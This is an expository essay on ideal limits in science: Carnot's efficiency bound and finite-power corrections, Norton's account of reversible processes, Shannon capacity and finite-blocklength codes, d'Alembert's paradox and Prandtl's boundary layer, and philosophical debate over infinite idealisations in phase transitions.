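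Suppose an engine were 60 per cent efficient between the same reservoirs. It could take 83 joules from the hot reservoir, deliver 50 joules of work and discharge 33 joules to the cold one. We could use that work to drive Carnot's engine backwards, so that it takes 50 joules from the cold reservoir and delivers 100 to the hot one. Together the two machines would need no outside work, and their only effect would be to move 17 joules of heat from the cold reservoir to the hot one. This would break the second law of thermodynamics, which in Rudolf Clausius's version forbids any process whose sole effect is to move heat from a colder body to a hotter one. The same argument rules out any engine more than 50 per cent efficient between these reservoirs.

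Carnot's argument also shows that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, because otherwise a more efficient one could drive a less efficient one backwards. A reversible engine filled with carbon dioxide would therefore also be exactly 50 per cent efficient. The ideal gas law can be wrong by a fifth or more about the pressure of carbon dioxide, but this error does not affect the bound. Carnot's own premises were worse than the gas law. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (Ouerdane, Apertet and colleagues, 2014) recounts that he thought heat was a substance that could not be created or destroyed, and that it drove an engine by flowing through it, as water drives a wheel. Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt the argument in the early 1850s on the modern view that an engine converts some of the heat into work.

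### The price of power

Carnot's engine has to be at the same temperature as a reservoir while the two exchange heat. But heat flows only when temperatures differ, and it flows more slowly as the difference shrinks. As the difference approaches zero, the time for one cycle grows without limit and the power, which is work per second, falls to zero.

An engine that delivers power must therefore run with a temperature gap, and the gap costs efficiency. *Light and thermodynamics* (2021) sets out a simple model of this. Heat enters the engine through a heat exchanger at a rate K(T_H − T), where T is the temperature of the engine's hot side and K measures how well the exchanger conducts. From T down to T_C the engine works reversibly, with efficiency 1 − T_C/T. The power is the product:

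P = K(T_H − T)(1 − T_C/T)

With reservoirs at 600 K and 300 K, and an exchanger that passes one kilowatt for each kelvin of difference, the formula gives:

| Temperature of the engine's hot side (K) | Heat taken in (kW) | Efficiency (%) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 590 | 10 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 550 | 50 | 45 | 22.7 |
| 500 | 100 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 424 | 176 | 29 | 51.5 |
| 350 | 250 | 14 | 35.7 |
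| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The power is greatest when T is √(T_H·T_C), here 424 K, and the efficiency is then 1 − √(T_C/T_H), or about 29 per cent. Physicists call this the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency, after Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, who popularised it in 1975. Jacques Yvon, a French reactor physicist, had presented the formula at a United Nations conference in Geneva twenty years earlier. According to Ouerdane and colleagues, the Soviet scientist Ivan Novikov then rederived it and called it "very useful for a rough calculation".

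The estimate's two main assumptions are that every loss occurs where heat enters or leaves the engine, with no friction or leakage inside, and that heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature. The estimate doesn't depend on the quality of the heat exchangers. *Fundamental aspects of steady-state conversion of heat to work at the nanoscale* (2016) gives the calculation for an engine with an exchanger on each side, and the two conductances cancel out of the efficiency.

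The efficiency at maximum power does depend on the law of heat flow. If heat flows in proportion to the difference in 1/T instead, this efficiency for our reservoirs is 25 per cent with an exchanger on the hot side only, and 33 per cent with one on the cold side only. These values are also the limits for *low-dissipation* engines, in which the entropy created in each stroke is inversely proportional to the time the stroke takes. *A piston-like polymer stochastic heat engine* (2026) gives the range for such engines as η_C/2 to η_C/(2 − η_C). *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* (Johal, 2019) shows that the square-root formula also appears in several different models, which helps to explain its appeal.

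The Curzon-Ahlborn formula agreed well with figures from actual power stations, and many people came to treat it as a universal upper bound for real engines. Ouerdane and colleagues reject this view, as does *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* (Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2016). They are right, because even within the simple model, an operator who gives up 22 per cent of the maximum power raises the efficiency from 29 to 40 per cent, which may be worthwhile if fuel is expensive. The formula is an estimate whose accuracy depends on its assumptions about how heat flows, whereas Carnot's proof makes no such assumptions.

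That leaves the question of whether some cleverer engine could combine Carnot's efficiency with useful power. The second law cannot settle it, since classical thermodynamics contains no time scale. Giuliano Benenti, Keiji Saito and Giulio Casati suggested that an engine in a magnetic field might manage it, and other physicists spent years looking for one. Then Shiraishi, Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, proved that essentially no classical engine can. They first showed that any flow of heat between an engine and its surroundings creates entropy, at a rate at least proportional to the square of the flow. From this they derived a ceiling on the power:

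P ≤ A·η(η_C − η)

Here A is a finite number that depends on the engine, its state and the cold reservoir. If A stays fixed and η_C is 50 per cent, the ceiling is highest at 25 per cent efficiency. It drops to 36 per cent of that maximum at 45 per cent efficiency, and to 8 per cent of it at 49 per cent efficiency.

Physicists have tried to get around the result by making A very large. In *Compatibility of Carnot efficiency with finite power* (2020), A grows without limit as the engine's relaxation times (how long it takes to settle after a disturbance) shrink to zero. The engine in *A Minimal Model for Carnot Efficiency at Maximum Power* (2023) would have to be infinitely large. Such engines may also be less reliable. According to *Universal trade-off between power, efficiency, and constancy in steady-state heat engines* (2017), a large class of engines cannot combine finite power, near-Carnot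 efficiency and steady output.

Shiraishi and colleagues left quantum engines out of their proof. *Approaching Carnot Efficiency at Finite Power* (2026) proposes a superconducting circuit that would use this exemption to come arbitrarily close to Carnot's limit while still delivering power. If the circuit works, it will restrict the scope of the theorem about power but will not violate Carnot's bound.

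### Norton's impossible process

Carnot's proof uses a reversible engine. If such an engine is contradictory, and not just hard to build, it is unclear how the proof can establish anything. Norton (2016), in *The Impossible Process*, argues that the engine is contradictory because a reversible process would have to meet two incompatible conditions. It would have to be slightly out of balance, or nothing would change, and yet consist entirely of balanced states, or it would run more easily in one direction than in the other.

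Textbooks often say that a reversible process happens "infinitely slowly". *Infinite Idealizations* (Norton, 2012) uses a table to show why no transfer of heat can fit this description. In the table's arbitrary units, a body at temperature 10 passes 100 units of heat to a body at temperature 9 in one unit of time, which creates 1.11 units of entropy, a measure of lost capacity for work. With a temperature difference of 0.1, the same transfer takes 10 units of time and creates 0.101 units of entropy. With a difference of 0.001, it takes 1,000 units of time and creates 0.001 units. A process at the limit would have to pass 100 units of heat with no temperature difference and create no entropy, but two bodies at the same temperature pass no heat, however long they are left in contact.

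Norton therefore uses "reversible process" as a label for a set of real processes, each slightly out of balance, with some as close to balance as we like. Values such as zero entropy belong to the limit of the set, and no single process has them. In the terms he uses elsewhere, they are approximations to slow real processes, not properties of an idealised one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave essentially the same account in 1903.

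Carnot's proof still works if we replace the ideal heat pump with a series of ever better real ones. A real pump that runs very slowly between our two reservoirs might need 51 joules of work, rather than the ideal 50, to deliver 100 joules to the hot side. The supposed engine with 60 per cent efficiency would supply those 51 joules from 85 joules of heat. Together, the two machines would still move 15 joules from cold to hot with no outside work, which breaks the second law. The same pump rules out every engine that is more than 51 per cent efficient, and a slower pump that needs 50.1 joules rules out every engine above 50.1 per cent. Since we can bring the work needed as close to 50 joules as we like, no engine can be more than 50 per cent efficient.

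*Reversible Processes in Classical Thermodynamics* (2025), a preprint, objects to Norton's word "approximation" because approximations in mathematics use the approximately-equal sign, whereas thermodynamics uses exact equations. The dispute is mainly about vocabulary, since Norton's limits are exact numbers and he derives the usual equations by combining inequalities about real processes.

His account does assume that a set of ever gentler processes exists, and at the scale of single molecules no such set exists. Random thermal motion can undo a molecular process as fast as a weak push drives it forward, so the push has to be strong enough to overcome this motion, and that unavoidably creates some entropy. Reversible processes are therefore a sound tool for analysing boilers and turbines but not molecular machines.

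*Not Quite Killing It* (Chua 2025) describes a case where nobody has yet found a repair like Norton's. Physicists often argue that black holes must lose mass because they give off radiation and energy is conserved. But in general relativity the total energy of a spacetime is conserved only if the spacetime has a suitable symmetry, such as staying the same over time, and a spacetime with an evaporating black hole changes. The change is very slow, but Chua argues that physicists have no suitable definition of "nearly symmetrical" here, so they cannot show that the conclusion carries over to realistic black holes. Chua does not deny that black holes evaporate, and there are other arguments that they do. Heat pumps don't raise this difficulty, because we can say how many joules a heat pump falls short by.

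### Shannon's limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a limit of the same kind for communication. A *channel* is anything that carries signals from a sender to a receiver. The *binary symmetric channel* carries one bit at a time and flips each bit independently with a fixed probability, say 11 per cent.

The simplest way to reduce errors is to repeat each bit. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate drops from 11 to 3.4 per cent, but the *rate*, the number of message bits per use of the channel, drops to a third. With five repetitions, the error rate is 1.1 per cent and the rate is a fifth. Under this method, a sender who wants almost no errors must accept a rate of almost zero.

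Shannon proved that this is wrong. Every channel of this type has a *capacity*, C. At any rate below C, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as we like, provided that the blocks of bits are long enough. At any rate above C there are none. For the binary symmetric channel with flip probability p,

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which for p = 0.11 is 0.50 bits per use.

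A rough count shows where the limit comes from. In a block of 1,000 bits the channel flips about 110, which can happen in roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways, so each message can arrive as any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. To avoid confusion, the receiver must set aside a separate group of that many strings for each message. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits exist, so there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages. Choosing one of them conveys 500 bits, or half a bit per use of the channel.

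It is harder to show that codes close to this limit exist. Shannon did so without designing any, using a method called *random coding*. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages. For each message, we toss a coin 1,000 times and record the results as its *codeword*, then give the full list to both sender and receiver. The sender transmits the codeword for the chosen message. The receiver searches the list for a codeword that differs from the received block in at most 140 places.

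Decoding can fail in two ways. The channel may flip more than 140 bits, which happens a little more than once in a thousand blocks. Or a wrong codeword may lie within 140 places of the received string. Each wrong codeword is a series of coin tosses unrelated to the received string, so the chance that any particular one comes so close is less than 2⁻⁴¹⁵. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, so the chance that at least one does is less than 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. On average over all possible lists, the receiver fails slightly more than once in a thousand blocks. At least one list must do as well as the average, so a good code exists. With longer blocks, the proportion of flipped bits stays closer to 11 per cent, and the same argument works for any rate below capacity.

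The proof doesn't identify a good list, but most lists are good, and at most one in ten can have a failure rate more than ten times the average. The main obstacle is the list's size. A list of 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords has about 10¹²⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Engineers can avoid storing the full list. *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, 2010) points out that the argument needs only pairs of codewords to be independent, so a random table of 400 by 1,000 bits can generate all the codewords by simple arithmetic. This makes encoding easy, but the receiver still has to find the nearest codeword among 2⁴⁰⁰, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for a random table.

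### Codes that people can use

Engineers took more than forty years to find practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit. They gave the codes enough structure for fast decoding while keeping much of the behaviour of random codes.

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced *turbo codes* in 1993. The sender encodes the same data twice with simple codes, the second time after shuffling the bits. The receiver has a decoder for each code, and the two decoders exchange estimates of every bit until the estimates agree. The first turbo codes needed a signal only about 0.7 decibels, or 17 per cent, stronger than Shannon's theoretical minimum.

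Robert Gallager invented *low-density parity-check* (LDPC) codes in the early 1960s, but computers were too slow for them and most engineers forgot them until the 1990s. In these codes, every bit is in a few checks, and each check requires a small group of bits to add to an even number. The decoder passes estimates back and forth between bits and checks. By 2001, researchers had designed LDPC codes that, for extremely long blocks, came within a few thousandths of a decibel of the Shannon limit.

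Erdal Arıkan's *polar codes*, published in 2009, combine many uses of a channel so that some of the combined bits get through almost perfectly and the rest are almost pure noise. The sender puts data only in the reliable positions. Arıkan proved that these codes approach capacity as the blocks get longer, and that computers can encode and decode them quickly. 5G phones use both LDPC and polar codes.

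### The cost of a short block

Capacity is a limit for blocks of unlimited length, but a phone call cannot wait for a block of a billion bits. Polyanskiy and colleagues worked out how much a sender loses by stopping at n bits. If ε is the error probability that the user will accept for each block, the best possible rate is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n)·Q⁻¹(ε)

Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε. V is the channel's *dispersion*, which measures how much the channel's behaviour varies by chance from one use to the next. TU Berlin's *The Normal Approximation* compares it to the volatility of a share price.

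For our channel, V is p(1 − p)[log₂((1 − p)/p)]², or 0.89. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, √(V/n) is 0.030 and Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09, so the best rate is 0.092 below capacity, or about 0.408. A smaller correction for this channel, (log₂ n)/2n, raises it to 0.413. A block of 1,000 bits can therefore carry about 410 message bits, rather than the 500 expected from capacity. The other 90 are needed for extra redundancy because the code must handle all but the worst thousandth of blocks, including some with 140 flipped bits.

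Halving the loss in rate takes a block about four times as long. The sender needs blocks of about 3,150 bits to reach 90 per cent of capacity. The best rate is 0.47 with blocks of 10,000 bits and 0.49 with blocks of 100,000.

Volker Strassen had found a similar formula in the 1960s. Polyanskiy and colleagues refined it and proved upper and lower bounds to check it against. For this channel and an error rate of one in a thousand, they proved an upper limit on the number of message bits any code can carry, and that some random code comes within three or four bits of that limit. At a length of 1,000, this leaves an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. Random codes are thus nearly the best possible even for short blocks, which does not follow from Shannon's theorem alone.

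These results let engineers judge a code against the best possible rate at its block length, rather than only against capacity. Polyanskiy and colleagues examined a family of LDPC codes that seemed to improve with longer blocks, because their rates moved closer to capacity. But the codes stayed about equally far from the best possible rate at each length. For the best codes of 2010, they concluded that about half of the gap to capacity was unavoidable at finite length, and that better designs could close the other half.

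They also found that very low error rates are often not worth the slower transmission they require. If a sender can repeat any block that fails, the fastest way to deliver 1,000 message bits over a channel like ours is to let about one block in sixty fail.

### Why being unbuildable is no objection

No one can build a reversible engine or send an infinitely long block, and Carnot and Shannon did not claim that anyone could. Their theorems set limits on real engines and real codes, and a real engine or code that exceeded its limit would refute the corresponding theorem. For example, the Carnot limit for a heat engine running between 600 K and 300 K is 50 per cent efficiency, so an engine that reached 55 per cent would show that something in Carnot's reasoning was wrong.

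The reversible engine and the random code also show that the limit is no higher than it needs to be. Conservation of energy already implies that no engine is more than 100 per cent efficient, but that bound is little help to somebody designing a turbine for 600 K, because the turbine can't get anywhere near it. Carnot's 50 per cent is more informative because slow engines can come as close to it as we like, so no lower limit follows from the two temperatures alone.

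Carnot's limit does not apply to a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy directly into electricity without first turning it into heat. Shannon's limit has premises too, and the capacity of 0.5 assumes that the channel flips each bit independently. Suppose that a radio link works perfectly 78 per cent of the time and produces pure noise in long bursts for the remaining 22 per cent. It also flips 11 per cent of its bits on average, but its capacity is close to 0.78. An engineer who measured only the average would set the limit far too low, and a good code would then exceed it. (Whether AIXI is a bound in this sense likewise depends on which agents satisfy the premises of the proofs about it.)

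The correction for codes is also more precise than the corrections for engines. The finite-length formula for codes uses the same description of the channel as capacity does, and proved bounds show that it is accurate to about 1 per cent at 1,000 bits. The corrections for engines that must deliver power need extra facts about how heat flows, and different reasonable assumptions give efficiencies from 25 to 33 per cent for the same two reservoirs. A code designer can therefore work out quite precisely how much improvement is still possible. A turbine designer can calculate the maximum efficiency from Carnot's formula, but has to study the particular machine to find out how far below that maximum a good design must fall.

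## Frictionless flow and infinite systems: when a small omission changes the answer

The ideal gas law becomes more accurate as a gas gets thinner, and a heat engine can come closer to Carnot's efficiency as it runs more slowly. In both cases, a system that nearly meets the ideal conditions behaves nearly as the ideal model does. But some models have a *singular limit*, where behaviour differs in kind from behaviour close to the limit, so leaving out something very small can change the answer completely. Frictionless fluid flow is a classic example.

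### D'Alembert's paradox

In the mid-eighteenth century, the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert worked out the force on a solid body in a steady stream of fluid. He assumed the fluid had no *viscosity*, the internal friction that makes honey pour more slowly than water. He calculated that there would be no *drag*, meaning no force in the direction of the stream. He knew this contradicted experience, and he left the paradox for later mathematicians to resolve.

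Conservation of energy explains why the drag vanishes. Suppose somebody tows a cylinder at constant speed through still water that has no viscosity. The water parts in front of the cylinder and closes up behind it, and this pattern moves with the cylinder unchanged. The water's kinetic energy therefore stays the same, and without friction none of it turns into heat. This means the tow rope supplies no energy, so it isn't pulling the cylinder forward and there is no drag for it to overcome.

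The pressure around the cylinder also shows that frictionless flow produces no drag. Take a cylinder 10 centimetres across in a wind of 10 metres per second. Where the air meets the front and stops, its pressure rises to 60 pascals above that of the surrounding air. The air then speeds up to 20 metres per second at the sides, where its pressure is 180 pascals below the surroundings. Without friction, it slows down again in exactly the same way, so the pressure at the back is also 60 pascals above the surroundings, and the push from behind cancels the push from in front.

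In a real wind, the pressure behind the cylinder is about 70 pascals *below* that of the surrounding air, and the drag on each metre of the cylinder is about 7 newtons. Engineers usually state drag as a *drag coefficient*, the force divided by ½ρU²A, where ρ is the fluid's density, U its speed and A the body's frontal area. The coefficient here is about 1.2, and for this cylinder it stays between roughly 0.9 and 1.2 at all wind speeds from 0.15 to 30 metres per second, whereas d'Alembert's theory gives zero at every speed.

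Air has very little viscosity, but leaving it out of the calculation removes all the drag. The *Reynolds number*, which is the speed times the width of the body divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity, compares the effects of inertia with those of viscosity. Here it is about 67,000, so the effects of inertia are much larger. Friction between the air and the surface accounts for only a few per cent of the drag, but the rest also depends on viscosity.

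### A small term that changes the solution

A simple equation shows how this can happen. Let ε be a small positive number, and look for a function y(x) between x = 0 and x = 1 such that

εy″ + y′ = 0, with y(0) = 0 and y(1) = 1

Here y′ is the slope of y and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The equation makes the slope decay exponentially, as a multiple of e^(−x/ε). Since y starts at 0, y itself must be a multiple of 1 − e^(−x/ε), and the condition at x = 1 fixes the multiple:

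y = (1 − e^(−x/ε)) / (1 − e^(−1/ε))

With ε = 0.01, y rises from 0 to 0.63 by x = 0.01 and to 0.993 by x = 0.05, and stays close to 1 after that. With ε = 0.001, the same rise takes a tenth of the distance.

If we set ε to zero, the equation becomes y′ = 0, so y is a constant. No constant equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the simplified problem has no solution. The term εy″ matters even when ε is small, because y″ is very large in the thin layer where y climbs. At x = 0 with ε = 0.01, y′ is 100 and εy″ is −100. Outside the layer the term is negligible, and y = 1 is an excellent approximation.

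However, the simplified equation doesn't determine which constant to use. If ε is −0.01, y stays close to 0 almost all the way across and jumps to 1 in a thin layer at the far end. Anyone leaving the term out therefore has to know at least the sign of ε.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

The equation of motion for a viscous fluid has the same structure, because the viscosity multiplies its highest derivatives. A viscous fluid touching a solid surface does not move relative to it. Without viscosity the equation cannot meet this condition, and the fluid slides past. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained to a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg how both descriptions could be useful. Friction matters in a thin *boundary layer* next to the surface, where the speed rises from zero to that of the stream, and the frictionless theory works well outside it. On a flat plate in our wind,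 the layer is about 2 millimetres thick 10 centimetres from the front edge.

The layer also explains the drag on the cylinder. Over the front half, the pressure falls in the direction of the flow and pushes the air along. Over the back half, the pressure should rise again. Air outside the layer moves fast enough to continue against the rise, but air inside it has lost speed to friction. This slower air stops, turns back and forces the stream away from the surface. The stream separates a little before the widest point, leaving a broad wake of low pressure behind the cylinder. Prandtl demonstrated the effect in a water tank, where sucking the slow layer away through a slit kept the stream attached for longer.

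Friction in a layer 2 millimetres thick can therefore rearrange the whole flow behind a body, so adding a little surface friction to d'Alembert's answer is not enough to correct it. The size of the error depends on the body's shape. The pressure rises gently along the rear of a long, tapered strut, and the stream stays attached almost to the end. The drag can then be a twentieth of that on a cylinder of the same thickness, and d'Alembert's prediction of zero drag is not far wrong.

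### Why the same theory works for lift

Engineers also use frictionless theory to calculate the lift on a wing, and it works well. The theory on its own allows many flows past the same wing, which differ in *circulation*, or how much the air tends to go round the wing as well as past it. More circulation means more lift. In most of these flows, the air would go round the sharp rear edge at infinite speed. The *Kutta condition* picks out the one flow that leaves the rear edge smoothly.

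For a thin flat wing tilted at an angle α to the wind, the theory then gives a lift coefficient of 2π sin α. (Engineers define this like the drag coefficient, but with the area of the wing seen from above.) At 5 degrees the predicted coefficient is 0.55, and measurements on ordinary thin wing sections agree to within several per cent. At around 15 degrees the boundary layer separates from the top of a typical wing and the wing stalls. The formula still predicts more lift at 20 degrees than at 15, but the real lift is lower.

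A real fluid leaves the rear edge smoothly because viscosity prevents the boundary layer from following the sharp turn. The Kutta condition thus adds one consequence of friction to a theory that otherwise has none. It selects one solution, just as the sign of ε determines whether to choose y = 1 or y = 0. Below the stall, lift barely depends on the amount of viscosity, so this condition is enough to predict it. The theory still gives zero drag for the same section of wing, so it can't be used to choose an engine. An idealisation can therefore be sound for one quantity and not for another, even in the same flow.

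### Why a finite kettle seems unable to boil

Physicists face another singular limit when they try to explain a *phase transition*, such as boiling, from the behaviour of molecules. At atmospheric pressure, water is liquid just below 100 °C and steam just above it, and the steam is about 1,600 times less dense. Thermodynamics represents this change in density as a jump, which appears as a sharp corner in a quantity called the free energy.

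Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, explain why the theory of molecules has trouble producing such a corner. In statistical mechanics the free energy is

F = −kT ln Z

where the *partition function* Z is a sum with one term, e^(−E/kT), for each possible state of the system, and E is that state's energy. Every term varies smoothly with temperature, and a sum of finitely many smooth terms is smooth. Its logarithm is smooth too, because Z is never zero. A system with finitely many states therefore has no corner in its free energy. By the thermodynamic definition it never changes phase, although kettles plainly boil.

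Textbooks avoid the problem by taking the *thermodynamic limit*, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. This works because an infinite sum can have corners. In 1944 Lars Onsager showed that the free energy of the two-dimensional Ising model, the grid of up-and-down arrows, has a singularity in this limit. Physicists had earlier disagreed about whether they needed the infinite limit, and Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, as Butterfield recounts in *Less is Different* (2011).

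A simple model of a magnet, in which each particle is an arrow pointing up or down, shows what happens as the number of particles grows. A single arrow in a magnetic field has an average magnetisation of tanh h, where h is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. This rises smoothly from nearly −1 to nearly +1 as the field goes from strongly down to strongly up. If N arrows are coupled so strongly that they always point the same way, the average per arrow is tanh(Nh). For one arrow, the swing from −0.96 to +0.96 takes a change in h of 4. For 10²⁰ arrows it takes only 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which at room temperature is less than a trillionth of the Earth's magnetic field. The curve is still smooth, and would jump only if the number of arrows were infinite.

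### Batterman's case for the infinite limit

Philosophers disagree about whether science can do without such idealisations. A survey by Fletcher and co-authors borrows the labels "essentialists" for those who think it cannot and "dispensabilists" for those who think it can. Batterman is the best-known essentialist. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004), he argues that the difference between two phases is a real physical discontinuity, so a faithful description must contain a mathematical discontinuity and not just a very steep smooth curve. He calls his own proposal, that we need infinite systems to understand finite ones, "manifestly outlandish".

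His argument relies most on critical points, which occur in magnets as well as fluids. Below its critical temperature, a magnet can stay magnetised without an outside field, and this magnetisation shrinks to zero as the temperature rises to the critical value. An older method, mean field theory, assumes that each arrow responds only to the average of all the others. It predicts that when a magnet comes a hundred times closer to the critical temperature, its magnetisation drops by a factor of 10, but the measured factor is about 4.5. The method fails because it ignores local fluctuations, which become correlated over very long distances near the critical point.

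Batterman also points out that the order of the limits matters. In the simple magnet, if we first reduce the field to zero with N fixed, the average magnetisation is zero for every N, and it stays zero as N grows. If we first make N infinite and then reduce an upward field to zero, the magnetisation stays at +1. He says the order also matters for the limits involving the number of particles and the critical temperature. He concludes that, near a critical point, we cannot correct for the infinite idealisation the way we can correct a model of a frictionless plane by adding a little friction.

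His other case is a dripping tap. As a drop breaks off, one body of water becomes two, and in the equations of fluid flow the neck between them shrinks to nothing in a finite time. Close to the break, the neck's thickness is the only length that affects its shape, so the shape at one moment is a scaled copy of the shape at another. Jens Eggers showed that the solution before the break can continue into a solution after it without any information about molecules. Water breaks in the same way whether it drips from a tap or flies off a wave. (The shape is not always universal. It depends on the starting conditions when the drop is much less viscous than the fluid around it.)

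The dripping tap shows that molecular detail can be irrelevant to a shape we can see, which is an important discovery. But this doesn't mean the neck is ever infinitely thin. Batterman himself says that the solution must fail when the neck is only a few atoms wide. At that scale, the break is a rearrangement of finitely many molecules.

### The replies

Butterfield accepts that we need infinite N to deduce a true discontinuity, but denies that the infinite system is physically real. He holds that a weaker form of the behaviour is real and already occurs at finite N. He endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. We can also require N to be large enough to exclude a system of four arrows in a square. This makes the term "phase transition" slightly vague, as the word "boil" already is.

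Menon and Callender think the infinite limit may supply a new concept, but that it gives no reason to think finite physics cannot explain phase transitions. Some physicists are trying to define phase transitions directly for finite systems. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) defines what counts as a large finite system and treats its phase transitions as "incipient singularities", which would become true singularities only in the infinite limit.

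Experiments support this side. Norton cites the physicist Michael Fisher, who noted that the sharp features of a phase transition are visibly rounded off in deliberately small samples. Butterfield explains that, near a critical point, measurements look like those of an infinite system as long as the distance over which particles are correlated is much smaller than the sample. When this distance approaches the size of the sample, the infinite peaks become tall finite ones. Norton adds that if a true discontinuity were proven in a kettle of water, it would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules.

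Batterman could answer that the best theory of critical points needs an infinite system. This theory, the *renormalisation group*, replaces each block of arrows, say three by three, with a single arrow that points the way most of them do. Repeating this step changes how strongly the arrows are coupled, except at a fixed point, which corresponds to the critical point. The behaviour of the couplings near the fixed point gives the correct rates of change, which mean field theory gets wrong. No finite grid is at the fixed point, because each step leaves it with a ninth as many arrows.

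Norton replies that the method works only because the grids are finite. Each step requires the old and new grids to have the same partition function, but for an infinite grid that function is zero or infinity, so the requirement is uninformative. The fixed point is what a series of finite systems approaches. I find this convincing as an account of what exists, but Batterman is right that the infinite limit does more than save effort, because physicists use it to find out which facts about the particles are irrelevant near the critical point. Those facts would be hard to identify from the partition function of 10²⁰ arrows.

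Fraser (2016), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems*, contrasts phase transitions with an ordinary use of infinity. Physicists often treat a long charged wire as infinitely long to calculate its electric field. For a wire one metre long, the result is off by 0.02 per cent at one centimetre from the wire's middle, but at one metre it is more than twice the true field. In this case, we can put the finite length back and see how the error changes.

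A magnet that becomes magnetised without an outside field is a harder case. In theory, a finite magnet with no such field has only one equilibrium state, which favours neither up nor down, whereas an infinite magnet below its critical temperature has one state that points up and another that points down. Fraser still thinks large finite systems can explain the success of the infinite model. He separates a magnet's actual magnetisation from its expected value. In the simple magnet with no field, the expected value is zero because up and down are equally likely, but the actual value is always +1 or −1, exactly as in the two infinite states.

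### Limits of properties and limits of systems

Norton's main objection to infinite systems is that their properties can differ from the ones we reach by taking a limit. He illustrates this with simple shapes, including one case where the two agree. Inserting a cylinder of length a between the halves of a sphere of radius 1 makes a capsule with surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a very long capsule.

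We can also stretch the sphere into a cigar-shaped ellipsoid of half-length a. As a grows, any section of fixed length around the middle looks more like a cylinder of radius 1, so the infinite cylinder is again the limit. But the ellipsoid's volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinite cylinder's ratio of 2 is about 15 per cent too low for every very long ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid, unlike the cylinder, tapers along its whole length however far we stretch it.

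Sometimes a property of a series of systems has a limit even though the systems themselves do not. The ratio of surface area to volume for a sphere of radius r is 3/r, which goes to zero as r grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from the centre. The limit of the ratio still describes large finite spheres correctly, and the risk is in assuming that an infinite sphere has that ratio.

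Infinite physical systems can also behave in ways that finite ones cannot. Norton describes an endless row of masses joined by springs, all at rest. Newton's laws allow the row to start moving without any cause. Each mass moves because the next one along pulls it, and there is no last mass whose motion would be left unexplained. A finite row left alone stays at rest for ever. Physicists rule out the uncaused motions by adding conditions to the infinite model, and they know which conditions to add because they already know how finite systems behave.

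Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, defends some infinite models against Norton with an example from biology. Chance makes the frequency of a gene change from one generation to the next, an effect that biologists call *drift*. A modeller can get an ideal gas by setting the size and attraction of the molecules to zero, but a typical model of inheritance has no parameter for drift that can be set to zero. Biologists often remove drift by assuming an infinite population instead. If each offspring independently has a 60 per cent chance of carrying a certain variant, the standard deviation of the variant's frequency is 15 percentage points in a population of 10, 1.5 in a population of 1,000 and 0.05 in a population of a million. Strevens agrees that the population size in such a model can't simply be set to infinity, but he argues that the resulting model without drift can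 still explain what happens in real populations.

### Laymon's condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition, due to Ronald Laymon, for carrying a conclusion from an ideal system over to a real one. Imagine refining the real system so that it comes closer and closer to the ideal. Its behaviour must then come closer and closer to the ideal behaviour. The same model can pass for one kind of behaviour and fail for another:

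| Ideal model | How real systems approach it | Passes for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless flow | Higher Reynolds number | Lift on a wing below the stall | Drag on a cylinder |
| Infinite cylinder | Longer ellipsoids | Width near the middle | Ratio of area to volume |
| Infinite magnet | More arrows | Magnetisation in a fixed field | Whether the magnetisation jumps |

The drag on a cylinder does not fall steadily towards d'Alembert's zero as the Reynolds number rises. At a Reynolds number of around 300,000, the boundary layer becomes turbulent and stays attached to the surface for longer, and the drag coefficient falls from 1.2 to about 0.3. It rises again to around 0.7 by a Reynolds number of a few million, so measurements that stopped at the drop could wrongly suggest that the drag was approaching zero.

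Laymon's condition is slightly too strict if it requires the behaviour to improve at every step. The gas law can fail that version, because its error may change sign while the gas is dense, before shrinking towards zero as the gas thins. The error only has to become as small as we need and stay that small. The condition also leaves out how close to the ideal we have to be. A magnet with 100 arrows and one with 10²⁰ belong to the same series, but only the larger one seems to switch all at once. To use an ideal model, we need some estimate of how fast the error shrinks.

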